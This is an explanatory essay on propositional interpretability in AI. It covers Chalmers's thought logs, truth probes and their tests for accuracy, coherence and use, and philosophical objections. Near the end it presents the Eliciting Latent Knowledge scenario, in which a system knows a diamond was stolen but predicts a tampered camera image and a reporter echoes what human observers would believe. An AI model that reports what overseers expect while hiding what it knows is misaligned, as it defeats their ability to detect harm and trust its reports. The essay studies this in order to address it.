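A natural language autoencoder describes what an activation represents, but usually leaves out whether the model believes this, wants it or is only considering it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to find out both what a system represents and what attitude it takes towards it. He calls this aim "propositional interpretability", which means explaining what a system does by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot outside, or assigning a probability of 0.5 to it being hot outside.

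If researchers find only that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, they can't tell whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", because the list of active concepts would be the same. Even knowing the whole proposition would not be enough to predict what the system will do. A system that represents a war as having broken out may believe that one has, have a war as its goal, or be supposing there is one to work out what would follow.

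Many current methods find only concepts. Chalmers describes how Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, similar to the ones in the addition study. One feature responded to texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified this feature, Claude kept writing about the bridge. A log of the features active at each word might include both "Australia" and "hot" whether the model accepted or denied that Australia is hot.

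Feng and colleagues came closer to recovering whole propositions. They trained one classifier to detect names in a model's activations and another to detect countries, then used a third to work out which name the model had tied to which country. This let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a model's activation at the final full stop, which is enough to tell "Ana phoned Ben" from "Ben phoned Ana". In both studies, though, the researchers had to decide in advance what kinds of parts to look for.

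### The thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that takes in the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change. He calls this "thought logging". In his example, put into words, the log of a chess program runs:

1. Goal: I win this game of chess.
2. Judgment, with 80% confidence: if I move my queen to f8, I will win.
3. Goal: I move my queen to f8.
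4. Action: I move my queen to f8.

No log could list all of a system's beliefs, because someone who believes that *p* arguably also believes that *p* or *q*, for every *q*, which makes the list endless. Chalmers suggests recording only currently active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations. Its lasting beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights, the numbers set by training. Alternatively, a researcher could search the system for attitudes that meet some criterion.

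Chalmers also proposes adding a "reason log", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and a "mechanism log", which would add the internal mechanisms responsible. No existing method can produce such logs broadly and reliably, and he expects the work to take decades.

### Thermostats and maps

Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs because they doubt that these systems have minds. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a wider category, "generalised propositional attitudes", which a system can have without a mind. A thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees, which resembles a belief, and aim at 70, which resembles a goal. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

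The category also includes states that are not like sentences. A mouse may have a map-like representation of the places around it, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Chalmers suggests describing the content of such a state as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure. This way, a log entry can be correct whether the system uses a sentence or a map. But a log written in English may need many entries for one map, just as it would take many sentences to say what a map of Britain shows.

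John McCarthy had defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats decades earlier. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought it would be most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely, but he also gave reasons to do it when we have a program's full text. For example, we may be unable to observe the program's current state, or a simulation may be a billion times too slow.

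McCarthy held that such ascriptions have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. He compares two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he placed his weight. They can settle this by watching a film, without describing a complete possible world, because they share a theory of skiing in which the bend of the knees can change while everything else stays the same. A claim that a machine would have acted differently if its intentions had been different can be just as definite, even if it seems to lose its meaning when someone tries to restate it in terms of every detail of the machine.

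He also noticed that people often repair a program by first working out that the program has a false belief, then looking at the details only enough to find out how the program represents that belief and what caused it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of ascribing beliefs that he calls the "intentional stance". We treat the system as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will act to further its goals based on those beliefs. For instance, we might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it "knows" that this would lose its rook. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs.

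He warns against picturing these beliefs as sentences in the head. Language forces people to be more precise than their attitudes are, as if diners ordering baked beans had to say how many they wanted. A log in English could introduce the same false precision. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy made the related point that most of the analysis still to be done would be compatible with the ancient Greek view that people think with the liver.

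Neither of them shows that we learn anything new about a thermostat by attributing beliefs to it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals. A physical explanation is unlikely to reveal what these actions have in common, but we can see it once we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. With an ordinary thermostat, one simple mechanism explains every switch, so attributing beliefs adds little. McCarthy accepts that the thermostat is a minimal case, but he compares including it to counting 1 as a number, which makes for a better theory of the larger numbers.

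### Interpreting Karl from scratch

Chalmers's project descends from a problem that Donald Davidson named "radical interpretation" in 1973. An interpreter who knows nothing about a person's beliefs, desires or language has to work out all three from how the person behaves. In 1974, David Lewis asked a similar question about a man called Karl, but gave the interpreter all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Lewis proposed that each answer should give Karl's attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses what he believes or desires.

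Nobody could collect all those facts about Karl, but researchers can collect nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network. Chalmers therefore proposes starting from the facts about the network's computation and adding facts about its environment where they matter.

To determine what a state represents, Chalmers draws on two principles that many philosophers combine. On the information principle, a state represents cats if it occurs when there are cats, under suitable conditions. On the use principle, a state represents cats if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. The use principle works better for abstract ideas, but a state's use is often compatible with more than one content. Most research on belief in language models starts with information because it is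 easier to measure.

### How a belief probe works

A belief probe is a classifier like the ones Dalton trained to detect carries. To make one, researchers run many simple true and false statements through the model and copy an activation from each. The probe receives the activations with the labels "true" and "false", but never the statements. A common type computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*a* + *b*)</sup>)

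where *a* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. To get *w*·*a*, the probe multiplies each number in *a* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the results. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. The researchers then try the probe on new statements.

A simpler type of probe uses the difference between two averages. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then the difference, *w*, is (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1), for which *w*·*a* is 4. A new statement whose activation is (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is more than 4, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe ignores the second number because its average is the same for true and false statements.

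*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that accuracy was highest in the middle layers of every model tested. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way a network trained to predict text can come to separate truth from falsehood. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model can predict later text better if it encodes whether the earlier text was true. Their very small model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. They found a similar pattern in larger, pretrained models.

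### Testing probes against four criteria

A probe that sorts statements correctly may still not have found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it treats logically related statements consistently, and gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a statement.
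- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as a thinker relies on beliefs, when producing its output.

People can reveal their beliefs by choosing between bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it, so they look for its beliefs inside the model. Their accuracy criterion plays a similar role to Davidson's "principle of charity", under which an interpreter must assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true, at least about obvious things such as whether it is raining.

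Recent probes easily meet the accuracy criterion on simple facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), their accuracy was nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But many other properties correlate with truth in a list of simple, well-known statements, including being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners.

The problem shows up with negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier kind of probe, which Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". On common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after they also trained it on some negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes in layers 4 to 10 that were trained on statements without "not" sorted negated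 statements almost perfectly the wrong way round. These probes may have detected whether the things a sentence mentions belong together, as Paris and France do even when the sentence contains "not".

In the middle layers, the same kind of probe sorted the negated statements well. This is progress on coherence, but coherence requires more than handling "not". If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, the probe should also give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" a high probability. Researchers can test some of this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should treat the two as alternatives.

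The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions in the activations that track truth, one that works for new topics and one that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that Ying and colleagues found a range of truth directions, from general ones to ones that apply only within a subject. A log could combine these, but its makers would have to know which to use for each entry. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for that, because a method that reads different statements at different layers can still be uniform if it works across subjects.

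Current practice reflects these worries. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes how well a probe works on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the researchers select layers by how well their probes do on the training statements, then check those layers by training probes on three of four subjects and testing on the fourth. They also test the fixed probes on altered versions of the model, since a probe fitted to the original might not read them correctly.

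Use is the hardest criterion to test. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, then shifted their activations along a supposed truth direction. This could change whether a model treated a statement as true. But a belief should affect more than a model's answers about whether a statement is true. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper.

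Eftekharizadeh's warning that a model may contain information it does not use applies here. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of two models contributed to a concept probe's score and which contributed to the next word the model outputs. Removing the parts that contributed only to the probe's score made the score collapse, but the output never changed in three of four comparisons and changed 25% of the time in the fourth. Removing parts that contributed only to the output changed it every time. These were not truth probes, though, and some parts contributed to both the score and the output.

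Some models have states in their middle layers that are accurate about simple facts, across several subjects and even when a statement is negated. By these standards, such states are belief-like to some degree. It is still uncertain whether a model relies on them generally, including when it gives advice or carries out a task.

### Belief, acceptance and reversed goals

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence. Acceptance guides action, has to be fairly coherent and can concern any subject. But it depends on what is at stake, whereas belief depends on evidence and changes less from one situation to another. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence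 separately and observe what the model does. Chalmers could include both attitudes in a log, but he would still need those experiments to know which one to record.

Chalmers suggests that if a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, the model is making different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. An entry for such a model should include the context, because the same proposition might need different entries in two conversations. A report of Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street would have to include the context too.

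Even a complete record of behaviour may fit several logs. Suppose the chess program moves its queen to f8. We could log that the program wants to win and judges that this move wins, or that it wants to lose and judges that this move loses. If we reverse all its goals and all its judgments about winning, the reversed log predicts the same moves. By the principle of charity, we should reject the reversed log, because it makes the program wrong about almost every position. Internal evidence may also help, if the program has a state that occurs when a position is winning.

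*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, doubts that such constraints always narrow the possible logs to one. It traces this concern to Quine and Davidson, and concludes that a log may depend partly on the interpreter's choices. This would be harmless if the remaining logs differed only as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do, but not if one log listed a dangerous goal that another omitted. Chalmers can reply that researchers should look for an experiment in which the two logs imply different behaviour. But if no experiment could distinguish them, it is hard to see what would make one correct.

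### Whether propositions are the right units

Another objection is that a system's internal units may not match sentences. Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was important when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered that layer so that the model produced "Rome", the model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed. But Chalmers reports that the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would make both completions, so "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" describes the result only roughly.

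Researchers' choice of concepts can also affect what they find. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on games of Othello, in which two players place black and white pieces on a board, then used probes to recover the position from the network's activations. Friedman and Duede note that classifying the pieces as "black" and "white" gives very different results from classifying them as "mine" and "yours". Once we know whose turn it is, both descriptions give the same position, so we cannot tell from the network's success at the game which description is closer to what it uses.

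Chalmers replies that a description can be useful without naming the units of the mechanism. A description of every computation might predict a system's actions better, but it would be very hard for people to understand and would not give the reasons for those actions. This reply seems right when people want to know roughly what a system will do and why. It is less convincing when two systems with the same log represent the same facts differently and so would behave differently in a new situation. For example, the altered Eiffel Tower model and a model that had really learned the tower was in Rome might have the same log entry until somebody asked about Rome.

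### Concepts with no human counterpart

Some of a system's concepts may correspond to nothing in human thought. This difficulty is central to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture stays the same. The system's internal state could then contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though it still predicts a picture of the diamond.

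Its owners might train a "reporter" to read this internal state and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the system knows gives the right answers, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the camera would think. Only the first would report a theft that people watching the camera had missed. Belief probes have the same weakness because they are trained on statements that people have already settled, and among those, the true statements are also the ones people would judge true.

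A good translation might also be hard to define. The system could predict events with concepts that divide the world differently from ours, so no part of its state stands for the diamond. We could still try to describe how the world would be if the state were correct, as we described Pierre's two cities without sharing his concepts. But for an advanced system, the description might be enormous, and people might be unable to check it. Chalmers accepts that our language may be unable to express some propositions, and suggests inventing new notation for them. The notation would help only people who could learn the concepts behind it, and he does not explain how they would learn them.

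### One log entry in detail

Suppose a thought log contains the entry "Judgment, with 80% confidence: if I move my queen to f8, I will win." The entry identifies the attitude as a judgment and gives a condition under which it is true. The table lists what the entry leaves open.

| Question | What the entry gives | What it leaves open | What evidence could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The program will win if it moves its queen to f8 | Whether "win" means winning on the board or a text that records a win | Cases where the position and the written result disagree |
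| Attitude | A judgment, with 80% confidence | Whether the program believes this or only accepts it in order to act | Changing the stakes and the evidence separately |
| Form | Nothing | Whether the program uses something like a sentence, a map of the board or neither | Changing one part of the state and checking which other judgments change |
| Process | Nothing | Whether it worked through future moves or recognised a familiar pattern | Tracing and interrupting the steps before the judgment |

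Researchers need to check confidence separately, because the program may contain no state that corresponds to 80%. They could offer it a second promising move and gradually improve that move. If the 80% figure is right, the program should switch when it judges the second move more than 80% likely to win.

The method used in the Othello study could help show whether a chess program's representation of the board is more like a map or a list of sentences. In that study, researchers changed the network's activity for a black piece on one square to its activity for a white piece, and the network's moves then better fit a board with a white piece there. Researchers could similarly move the queen in the chess program's representation. If the representation is like a map, the program's judgments about which squares the queen attacks and which pieces she protects should all change at once. If it is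 like a list of sentences, changing "the queen is on f7" might leave those judgments as they were until the program worked them out again.

A reason log would add some information about process. It might record that the program judged the move to be winning because it judged that the enemy king had no escape. But it would leave out the steps between those two judgments, just as the report that Ana thinks the shop is shut because she thinks it is Sunday leaves out the steps between her two beliefs. Researchers would have to trace the computation to find those steps, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude added 36 and 59.
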